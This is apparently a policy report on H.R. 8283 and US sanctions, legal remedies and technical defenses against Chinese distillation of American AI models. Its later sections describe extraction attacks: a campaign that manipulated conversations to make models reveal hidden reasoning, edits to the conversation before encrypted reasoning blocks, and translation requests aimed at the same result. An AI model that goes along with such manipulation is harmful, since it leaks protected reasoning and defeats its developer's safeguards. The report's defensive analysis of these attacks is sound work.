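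The bill applies IEEPA's penalties to anyone who breaks a freeze. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Treasury raises the fixed amount for inflation and set it at $377,700 in January 2025. A willful violation is a crime, with a maximum fine of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

Suppose an American software company pays a blocked developer $2,000 for API access. Twice the payment is only $4,000, so the company could owe up to the fixed amount of $377,700. A bank that transferred $3 million for the same developer could owe up to $6 million. Civil penalties can apply even if the company or bank didn't know it was breaking the rules.

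The people most likely to face these penalties are therefore Americans who deal with the copier. The copier's own punishment is losing its property and its American business. It could also face these penalties if it caused someone else's violation, for example by using a front company to get payments through an American bank.

### Challenging a freeze in court

Unlike a place on the Attackers List, a freeze would clearly have legal consequences that a judge could review, but the company's case would still be hard to win.

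Casey and colleagues describe court decisions that let the Treasury freeze property without warning, because an owner who was warned could move the money first. The government may also show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. In 2012, a federal appeals court found that the Treasury had violated an American charity's rights by giving it too little notice and no unclassified summary of the classified evidence. The court still left the charity's terrorist designation in place because it was confident that better procedures would not have changed the result.

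A foreign company may have fewer rights than the charity did. In 2020, a federal court in Washington ruled that a foreigner with no substantial connection to the United States could not claim constitutional due process. The court still reviewed whether the Treasury's decision was arbitrary, a test that favors the government. A Chinese developer with a California office might be able to claim due process, while one with no American presence could probably challenge the decision only as arbitrary.

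### What American users would have to stop

The effects on Americans would depend on how they use the blocked developer's models. If the President froze Moonshot's property, for example, the effects would differ between Americans who buy access to its Kimi models and those who use the weights it publishes.

An American company that paid Moonshot for API access would have to stop and put any money it already owed into a blocked account. Using Kimi through an American cloud provider that runs the published weights on its own servers would be safer, because the company would pay the provider rather than Moonshot. But a provider that shared that revenue with Moonshot would have to end the arrangement. Just Security notes that a freeze would affect hosting and licensing as well as payments.

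Many American companies have downloaded Chinese models and run them without paying the developer. Whether freezing Moonshot's property would affect companies that run its Kimi models depends first on whether Moonshot still has a legal interest in the copies. OFAC defines property broadly enough to include copyrights and contracts, and Moonshot releases its weights under a license, so the Treasury could argue that anyone who runs Kimi is dealing in Moonshot's property.

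The user's best reply is that Moonshot has already given its permission and gets nothing more when someone runs the model. Copyright also may not protect weights, because a training program produces them automatically. If it doesn't, Moonshot may have little legal interest in a copy on someone else's computer. A federal appeals court accepted a related argument in November 2024, when it ruled that the Treasury could not block certain cryptocurrency software because nobody could own or control it. The user's argument is weaker, because Moonshot claims to own the weights.

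The permission Moonshot has already given would not be enough for some users. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China found that new Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which they could not sign with a blocked developer. An American website that hosted Moonshot's official downloads might also have to remove them, even if other people's copies stayed online, because hosting is a service to Moonshot.

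Companies would also have trouble finding out whether the freeze affected them. The committees point out that a developer can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. An American hospital might buy scheduling software without knowing that it contains Kimi. If running the model violated the freeze, the hospital could face a civil penalty even if it didn't know, although the Treasury would probably treat it more leniently than a company that did.

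The Treasury could prevent much of this disruption with a general license, which permits a whole category of dealings without individual applications. When the government sanctioned five Chinese entities in October over the theft of Google's trade secrets, it allowed some wind-down transactions until January 19, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). Three months would be enough to cancel an API subscription but might not be enough to replace a model inside a large product, which the committees say can take months of work.

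### Could the exemption for information cover weights?

Even if downloaded weights count as Moonshot's property, IEEPA may prevent the President from restricting them. In 1988, Congress barred presidents from using the law to regulate the import or export of informational materials. It expanded the list of examples in 1994, and the list, which isn't exhaustive, now includes publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. Because H.R. 8283 acts "pursuant to" IEEPA and doesn't remove this limit, the limit would presumably apply to a freeze under the bill.

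A technical paper about Kimi would almost certainly qualify. The weights are a harder case. They resemble the contents of a CD-ROM because they are a published file of numbers that anyone can copy and study. But most people download them to run as software, and courts have been reluctant to treat software as information.

In 2008, a federal court in Arizona upheld a rule that software does not qualify if export controls cover it. That rule might not exclude Kimi, because American export controls have generally not covered published models. Even the Biden administration's 2025 rule on exporting weights exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Commerce Department could extend controls to published models. Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the department's short-lived June order on Anthropic's models could set a precedent for treating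 other models as controlled technology.

The exemption has another limit, which excludes material that did not fully exist when the transaction took place. An appeals court upheld this limit in 2011 in the case of a man who had marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian buyers. The exemption could still protect a downloaded copy of Kimi's weights, because the file exists before the download. It might not protect the replies an API customer gets from Moonshot's servers, because the model writes each one only after the customer asks for it.

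Users of Chinese apps have had more success with the exemption. In 2020, the Trump administration used IEEPA to restrict business dealings with TikTok, and said its rules did not stop users from exchanging information. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because they would have indirectly cut off the videos people shared. An American who relied on published weights could argue that a ban on hosting them would have the same effect. The government would answer that a model, unlike a video, is a tool rather than speech.

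No court appears to have decided whether weights are informational materials. The user has the better argument that the exemption covers weights a developer has already published, because it is broad and applies to commercial as well as free exchanges. If judges agreed, a freeze under H.R. 8283 could stop Americans from paying Moonshot for its services but not from downloading its models.

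## What would the bill add to powers the government already has?

H.R. 8283 would give officials new duties but little new power. The Commerce Department can already put a foreign developer on the Entity List for copying American models, and the President can already freeze its property after declaring a national emergency. The bill would make officials investigate, vote and report to Congress by set dates. These requirements could matter because Commerce appears to have held back from listing Chinese companies to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

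### Claims in American courts

A breach-of-contract claim fits unauthorized distillation well, because AI companies' terms of service forbid it. Collecting money would be harder, since a Beijing laboratory that bought accounts from a reseller could say it never agreed to the terms, and Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against a company that had scraped public posts, because X was in effect using its terms to build a private copyright system. An AI company that sues over text it doesn't own could face the same objection.

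The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against hacking, forbids access to a computer without authorization. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with valid access to information don't break this law by getting it for a forbidden purpose. The law therefore probably doesn't cover the start-up in Lyon, which opened its account honestly and then broke a ban on training. A laboratory that Anthropic has banned, and that comes back under false names, is much more likely to have broken it. Prosecutors could also charge the laboratory with ordinary fraud if it paid with stolen cards. But suspects abroad are hard to prosecute, as *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, points out.

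The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue over the theft of valuable information it has kept secret. A model's weights could qualify, but a distiller gets only answers, which the company sells to its customers. The act also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. The company's best reply is that the act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that a rival might steal a trade secret by using a bot to copy much of an insurance-quote database, even though the website gave each quote to anyone who asked. Claude's reasoning might support a stronger claim because it is hidden. Huxiu notes that it would also be hard to prove that the answers a rival collected produced its model's abilities.

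Copyright is the weakest of these tools. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes on its own has no copyright. On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department also told the court hearing the New York Times's case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, contrasts that brief with the security agencies' condemnation of Chinese distillation about a week later and argues that the two positions are inconsistent. The criticism is fair as to copyright, and a Chinese laboratory could cite the brief in its own defense, but the brief wouldn't excuse false accounts or stolen cards.

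### Penalties available without the bill

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 applies to foreign companies that knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. It is tougher than H.R. 8283 in that the President, after identifying such a company, must impose at least five penalties from a list that includes a property freeze and placement on the Entity List, or waive them in the national interest. But to use the act against a distiller, the President would first have to decide that the copied answers contained trade secrets.

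President Obama's 2015 order on malicious cyber activity, which later presidents amended, authorizes the Treasury to freeze the property of foreigners who use computers to misappropriate trade secrets or other economic resources for commercial advantage. The activity must also pose a significant threat to the United States. The national emergency underlying the order is still in force, so the President wouldn't need to declare a new one. The Treasury could argue that collecting millions of answers from an AI model through thousands of false accounts is misappropriation, but that argument seems untested.

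Of the government's existing powers, the Entity List fits best, because its broad standard doesn't require proof of a hack or a stolen secret. Perpetrators are already eligible for listing and sanctions, although FDD Action says the bill "makes perpetrators eligible" for them. AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) pointed out in October that the administration already had several tools to counter the copying.

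| Tool | Beijing laboratory using false accounts | Lyon start-up openly breaking a training ban |
|---|---|---|
| Contract claim | Good claim, hard to collect | Good claim, easier to collect |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Probably a violation, hard to prosecute | Probably no violation |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Possible, especially for hidden reasoning | Unlikely to succeed |
| Copyright | Very weak | Very weak |
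| 2022 intellectual property act | Possible if the answers contain trade secrets | Unlikely to apply |
| 2015 cyber order | Arguable but untested | Unlikely to apply |
| Entity List | Available | Hard to justify |
| H.R. 8283 | An attack, with optional penalties | An attack, with optional penalties |

Existing law gives officials several ways to pursue the Beijing laboratory. The bill's definition would matter more for the Lyon start-up, which the sponsors don't seem to want to punish.

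### What the executive branch has done since April

The White House science office issued its memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on April 23, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major US response to the AI companies' complaints. The memo went to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. As Just Security quotes it, the memo commits the administration to four things:

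- telling American AI companies about large-scale foreign distillation attempts, including the tactics and who is behind them
- helping companies coordinate their defenses with one another
- working with industry on ways to detect distillation and limit the damage
- exploring "a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable

Three of these would help companies defend themselves. In the fourth, the government promises only to consider options for punishment. It has since taken several more steps, some of them concerning chips.

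| Date in 2026 | Step | Aimed at | New legal restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24 | State Department reportedly warns foreign governments about three Chinese developers | Distillation | No |
| May 31 | Commerce guidance on chips for Chinese-owned firms abroad | Chips | No, it explains an older rule |
| July 22 | White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable | Distillation | No |
| September 8 | Security agencies name six Chinese companies | Distillation | No |
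| October | Sanctions on five Chinese entities over Google's secrets | Trade-secret theft | Yes |
| November 19 | Rule on remote use of advanced chips takes effect | Chips | Yes |
| November 24 | Commerce announces seven additions to the Entity List | Chips | Yes |

The government has imposed legal restrictions over chips and more conventional theft, but it has responded to distillation only with warnings, accusations and offers of help.

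Besides restricting data centers that serve Chinese companies, the November rule adds license requirements for advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule applies to Chinese developers whether or not they have copied anything, so they can't avoid it by giving up distillation.

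Chip restrictions may hurt distillers more than any of the warnings, because distillers need chips to train on the answers they collect. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

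The November additions to the Entity List included a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the six companies in the September advisory. But Commerce acted over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, as *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) explains. The other six companies added were affiliates of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In the rule, Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

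### What the bill would add

The statutory definition would be most useful for a freeze, because officials could act against a laboratory for a model extraction attack without showing that it had hacked a computer or stolen a trade secret. Courts also tend to defer more to a President when Congress has expressly approved the action. CBO says the bill would expand the administration's authority over transactions with sanctioned foreigners and prohibit some dealings that current law permits. But those dealings would become illegal only if the President imposed a freeze, which IEEPA already allows.

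The deadlines would be new and would bind a later administration that had lost interest in NSTM-4, but the bill sets no penalty for missing them. The duty to publish a list would also be new, although agencies can already name companies without such a duty, as they did in the September advisory. The reports to Congress are probably the most valuable addition. If Commerce told two committees that a company had copied American models on a large scale but then took no action, members could call in Commerce officials and ask why.

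The required vote on the Entity List would not ensure that a company is added, because Commerce can leave approved additions unpublished. In June 2026, a Reuters investigation found that the End-User Review Committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the list the year before, but Commerce had not published the additions. The report, carried by Malay Mail as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), cited people familiar with the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese parties since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions. By the time of the report, Commerce had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. BIS did not directly answer Reuters's questions about the delay.

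DeepSeek's case supports the view that Congress shouldn't leave the matter to the executive branch. A State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and tried to get advanced chips through shell companies. If the Commerce Department would not publish a listing on those grounds, it might not publish one for distillation either.

But the bill would not have solved that problem, because the committee had already voted. Section 5(a) requires a decision on whether companies "should be added" to the list, but it doesn't require Commerce to publish the additions or tell Congress how the committee voted. It also puts Kessler's office in charge of holding the vote. Commerce could meet the deadline, record a vote in favor and still leave the company off the published list.

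Diplomacy doesn't always stop Commerce from acting. It issued the November chip rule the same week President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). But the circumstances were unusual, and Commerce evidently acted under pressure from elsewhere in the government. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned in a scandal that drew attention to Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

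That episode gives some support to both sides of the debate over H.R. 8283. The bill largely duplicates existing powers, and a President who doesn't want to penalize a Chinese developer could sign it and still impose no sanctions. Just Security, which values that discretion for bargaining, argues that the public list and repeated assessments would let Congress see whether sanctions follow. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on Congress pressing Commerce after each report.

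### Proposals for filling the gaps

Soon after NSTM-4's release, IAPS identified three gaps in it. The memo didn't connect distillation with chip exports, didn't address Chinese companies renting American chips abroad, and didn't specify which legal powers the government would use against copiers. IAPS illustrated the connection with chips using DeepSeek's V4 model, which DeepSeek reportedly trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably with the help of distillation. The November rule partly closes the gap on rented chips. IAPS suggested penalizing copiers through the Entity List and the 2022 intellectual property act.

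IAPS's amendments to the bill would expressly allow Commerce to share companies' reports confidentially with other agencies, which would help whoever advises the President on a freeze. They would expand the assessment to cover legal barriers that keep AI companies from cooperating, and ways to prevent and respond to attacks as well as detect them. They would also have Commerce update Congress at least annually for five years instead of three.

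Another amendment would bar federal agencies from using, "directly or indirectly", any AI model developed by an entity of concern, with exemptions for research and national security. IAPS justifies the ban by citing such entities' reliance on extraction attacks. But everyone located in China is an entity of concern, so the ban would cover Chinese models whose developers had never copied anything. It could also keep agencies from buying American products, such as Cursor's, that are built on Chinese open-weight models. Limiting the ban to companies that Commerce had identified as attackers would fit the stated reason better.

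IAPS's trade-secret amendment could have the largest effect, because it could make the 2022 act's tougher penalties available. But the President would still have to find that the theft posed a significant threat.

Just Security puts more emphasis on what the government can do without new legislation. It recommends that the State Department warn Beijing directly about the consequences of further copying, and that CISA and the intelligence agencies help AI companies with their defenses. Penalties would start with the Entity List, then move to limited measures under IEEPA, with a full freeze held in reserve. It says Congress could also protect AI companies that share warnings by adding a safe harbor when it renews the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which was due to expire on September 30.

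Its article also discusses industry groups' worry about the burden on American cloud providers, which would have to check whether their customers were listed companies or affiliates. It recommends licenses and wind-down periods to limit the disruption.

Neither set of proposals deals with what happened to DeepSeek's listing. Congress could do so by requiring Commerce to publish each addition within, say, 30 days of the committee's approval or explain the delay to Congress in writing. The President could still delay a listing during trade talks, but Congress would know about it.

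## Would the threat of sanctions stop the copying?

The threat would probably restrain some large Chinese companies with business abroad, if they believed the U.S. government would carry it out. It would have less effect on developers that have already lost their American suppliers, and very little on small account sellers. So far, better technical defenses have the clearest measured effect. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its new measures had cut the amount of data that distillers collect from Claude by about 90 to 99%.

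### The copier's calculation

A company that cares only about money will not copy a model if the chance of a penalty, multiplied by the loss the penalty would cause, exceeds the gain from copying. Suppose distilling an American model is worth $200 million to a Chinese developer, which sees a 30% chance of a penalty. To deter the developer, the penalty would have to cost it more than about $667 million, because 30% of $667 million is $200 million.

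That 30% might be the product of an 80% chance that Commerce identifies the developer, a 75% chance that officials then approve a penalty, and a 50% chance that the government then puts it into force. DeepSeek's approved but unpublished listing suggests the last figure could be much lower. If it were 10%, the overall chance would fall to 6%, and the loss would have to exceed $3.3 billion.

For the threat to work, stopping must also make a penalty less likely. If the developer sees a 30% chance of a penalty when it copies and a 20% chance when it doesn't, copying adds only 10 percentage points of risk, and the loss from a penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. This is a problem for the bill because the US government often restricts Chinese AI companies for other reasons. It listed Zhipu over alleged military work and an Alibaba subsidiary over chips. In October it ordered federal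 civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

The result also depends on what the company has to lose. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Business | Gain from copying | Loss from a penalty | Chance of a penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with many foreign customers | $200 million | $3 billion | About 7% |
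| Developer already cut off from US supplies | $200 million | $100 million | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Small account seller | $2 million | $100,000 | Even certainty isn't enough |

A developer with foreign customers might lose dollar payments, cloud contracts and overseas partners, so even a fairly small chance of a freeze should worry it. For a developer in Zhipu's position, another listing would change almost nothing, and a freeze would hurt it only to the extent that it still has American business or dollar income. An account seller can register a new company and build a new website, so it would lose roughly what it costs to reopen.

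### Why supporters expect penalties to work

FDD Action argues that the bill's penalties would make extraction attacks "cost more than they yield". Just Security contends that Chinese laboratories now gain a great deal from these attacks at minimal cost, and that private defenses alone cannot change this. A laboratory whose account is banned can usually buy another.

Anthropic's experience supports the point about bans. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, said in July that it was closing "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that facilitated distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If copiers can keep going while losing accounts at that rate, they evidently treat bans as a routine part of their work.

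Chhabra also put the American lead at six to nine months and thought it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. By those figures, copying gained Chinese developers three to 12 months. That could be worth far more than $200 million to a leading developer, and the penalty would have to be correspondingly larger to deter copying. But Chhabra's estimate comes from a company that wants tighter controls on its Chinese rivals, and it can't be confirmed from public evidence.

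Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that the gain from copying is so large, partly because DeepSeek had built some of China's most powerful models even though Anthropic had reported only 150,000 exchanges with it. Anthropic's later count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July weakens that argument, though it doesn't show how much DeepSeek's earlier models depended on Claude. If the gain is small, a mild penalty would be enough to deter copying, but there would also be less reason to risk a trade dispute over it.

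Supporters also expect public naming to warn a copier's partners and investors. Events in 2026 offer little evidence that naming alone stops the copying. Anthropic attributed heavy traffic to Moonshot and DeepSeek in the three months after the State Department's April warning, which reportedly named both. An official public list might influence a bank more than a diplomatic message does, but the press had already named both companies and they apparently continued.

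The threat of sanctions may deter investors more easily than developers. In October, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities over Google's trade secrets. One was MiraclePlus, a program that had given another of the five seed capital in return for a stake (ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). Other funds now have a reason to ask a young AI company where it got its technology. H.R. 8283's penalties cover only attackers and account sellers, not investors, but freezing a company's assets could still destroy much of the value of an investor's stake.

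The argument for sanctioning account sellers is that one network can serve several laboratories, so closing it would disrupt them all. Penalizing a seller by name would achieve little if it could quickly reopen under another. Sanctions would work better through the businesses the seller relies on. American payment processors and hosting companies would have to drop a blocked seller, and if they also recognized its owners under a new company name, reopening would be slower and more expensive. Recognizing the owners would take continual investigation, which five employees at Commerce may struggle to provide.

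### Would Washington carry out the threat?

Just Security favors the bill's approach but concedes that skeptics can point to a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft, which it calls a fair warning. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may be more useful as punishment or a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation, and wants officials to weigh their effect on trade.

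A Chinese developer might doubt the threat because the official who made it was also handling trade talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese AI developers in July. In September, he was due to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng for the final preparatory talks before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, according to The Star's *Scott Bessent confirms weekend meeting with He Lifeng* (2026). The developer could reasonably conclude that whether it was sanctioned depended at least as much on the trade talks as on its own conduct.

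Reuters reported in July that the sanctions threats could also unravel efforts to start a US-China dialogue on AI safety (BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* (2026)). An official who thinks such a dialogue might prevent an accident with a powerful model could prefer it to penalizing Moonshot.

Beijing has promised to respond but has rarely explained how. In July, its Ministry of Commerce called the threatened sanctions "AI hegemony" and said it would take all necessary measures against actions that substantially undermined China's interests (China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026)). Two days after the September advisory, the ministry rejected the accusations again (Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). After the October sanctions, it again promised "necessary measures"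 but did not specify them, as ABC News noted.

These protests are a poor guide to what Beijing will do, because it objects to most American technology measures, including ones that haven't passed. In July, when senators planned to add three export-control bills to the defense bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "inserting negative content about China" in the draft (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

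China does sometimes retaliate. In August it took countermeasures against American firms in response to US sanctions, according to a CNN report relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026). Analysts still expected the September summit to go ahead unless one side took major action or breached the other's core interests (The Star, *Will latest trade ‘speed bump’ slow China-US ties*, 2026). Freezing a small laboratory's property probably wouldn't count as major action, but freezing Alibaba's might, since it would disrupt much ordinary commerce. China's response could then hurt American farmers or manufacturers with no connection to AI.

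The October sanctions suggest that Washington can penalize small Chinese firms without ending talks. Two days after the announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce demanded that Washington revoke its restrictions, but it also asked the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", Beijing Review reported. But the companies that H.R. 8283 could deter most easily, because they have the most foreign business to lose, are also the ones whose punishment would cause the biggest diplomatic dispute.

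Even if the government were determined to act, sanctions could come too late to stop the release of a copied model. Moonshot has usually left about six months between major releases, and Commerce would have 180 days for its first assessment. Moonshot could start collecting answers from American models when the assessment began and publish a finished open-weight model before Commerce named anyone. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Other developers could then build on them without legal risk, so many would benefit from the copying but only Moonshot would be penalized. The penalty could still discourage Moonshot from copying again.

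### What earlier penalties achieved

The most encouraging precedent is from 2015. That summer, the Obama administration signaled that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. In September, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security researchers saw far fewer Chinese intrusions in the following months. But the decline had begun in 2014, before the threat, and American officials later accused China of breaking its promise. The threat may have helped for a while. It was also aimed at hacking that Beijing was thought to direct, whereas the agencies have said only that the Chinese government probably knows about distillation.

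A listing can cripple a company that depends on American equipment. In 2018, Commerce put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker accused of using secrets stolen from the American company Micron, on the Entity List. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. A federal judge acquitted the company of the theft charges in 2024. An AI developer is harder to stop this way, as Zhipu's progress on Huawei chips shows.

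The October 2026 case is the closest to AI copying, and it moved slowly. In 2024, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded one of the sanctioned companies. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026, and the sanctions came nine months later. ABC News reported that a judge had since dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, and that the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal. A developer that releases a new model every six months might not worry much about a penalty that takes more than two years.

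### What technical defenses have achieved

American companies can also reduce what a copier gains. The oldest defenses are regional limits and identity checks. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers didn't keep out laboratories that used resellers, but such rules force copiers to pay for false accounts. Stricter identity checks could raise the price. If a replacement account cost $50 instead of $2, replacing a network of 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million instead of $40,000. That is still cheap for a large laboratory, but it would hurt a reseller with thin margins. Stricter checks would also require honest customers to give more personal information and wait longer to start.

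Hiding a model's reasoning makes each answer less useful for training. Anthropic tested this by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The difference is large enough to matter to a developer, but summaries still produced a capable student. Without the student's score before this training, it is impossible to tell how much of the benefit Anthropic removed.

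Hiding the reasoning also fails if users can trick the model into repeating it. On September 30, OpenAI disclosed that it had disrupted a campaign to do this that had begun by early July. The operators got the models to reveal their hidden reasoning by manipulating the conversations, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases (OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*).

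Anthropic's newest measures are meant to stop distillers from getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers, explains the main one. Customers receive Claude's reasoning only as an encrypted block, and distillers had been editing the conversation before the block to make Claude print its contents. When a customer's software sends a block back, Anthropic's servers now check that everything before it is unchanged. If something has changed, they return an error, or remove the block if the customer has chosen that option.

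On four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the check covers only API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Older accounts can still edit their conversations on those models, which presumably makes the accounts more valuable to resellers. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account. On several recent models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account, so a distiller whose account is banned by Anthropic can't simply move its saved blocks to a new account.

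Anthropic added two further layers, which 许 describes. Classifiers look for and block attempts to extract reasoning, such as a request to translate Claude's earlier thoughts into another language. Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits on accounts with repeated attempts, and since September 24 it has charged for the blocked requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some of them within two hours of an attack. This figure is hard to reconcile with Chhabra's figure of millions a week, though the two may cover different kinds of account.

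Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the 90 to 99% reduction to these methods and describes the evidence as early. The figure means that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. It doesn't measure how many final answers they still collect, or how much worse their models have become. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to recognize, so the measured decline could partly reflect distillers switching to new methods that it misses.

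| Defense | Measured effect | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Regional limits | No figure; resellers got around them | People in excluded countries lose access |
| Identity checks | No figure | More personal information, slower sign-up |
| Summarized reasoning | Student scored 71.8% instead of 80.4% | Developers can't inspect the full reasoning |
| Anthropic's 2026 measures | 90 to 99% less reasoning extracted | Software changes and some wrongly blocked requests |

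The software changes can be a nuisance because many programs shorten long conversations to save money, insert reminders, or switch tools partway through a job, any of which can alter the text before a block. A developer who chooses to have blocks removed can keep working, but Claude can then no longer see its earlier reasoning and may write much more text, which the developer pays for. People who use Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

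Anthropic says the classifiers' false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that means 0.1% of honest requests, a business that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 blocked, and would pay for them. Anthropic also says, according to 许, that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of distillers' requests.

### Do sanctions and defenses reinforce each other?

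Sanctions and better defenses should work well together, because defenses reduce the gain from copying and sanctions increase the expected loss. If better defenses cut a Chinese developer's gain from $200 million to $20 million, a 30% chance of losing about $67 million would be enough to deter it. Cutting the data it can collect by 90% may reduce its gain by less than 90%, since a developer can learn a lot from a small, well-chosen collection. But even halving the gain would halve the penalty needed.

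Sanctions could also make it harder for copiers to get around Anthropic's defenses by moving to another company's model. Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar protections. According to 许, it acknowledges that the industry's incentives often discourage this, because protection is expensive and distillers are paying customers. A freeze would change those incentives, because any American company that kept serving a blocked developer could face a civil penalty, even if the developer had used a false name. Companies would then have more reason to check who their customers were. An Entity List listing wouldn't give them that reason, because answering a listed company's prompts is usually lawful.

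Companies' defenses and the threat of sanctions could work against each other. Copiers who face better defenses may spread their requests across more accounts or buy transcripts from brokers, which would make them harder for Commerce to identify. The defenses could also weaken the political case for penalties. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has suggested that companies' own protections reduce the need for the government to step in, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. That view is reasonable for Claude if Anthropic's figures are accurate, but it leaves out American models whose owners have done less to protect them.
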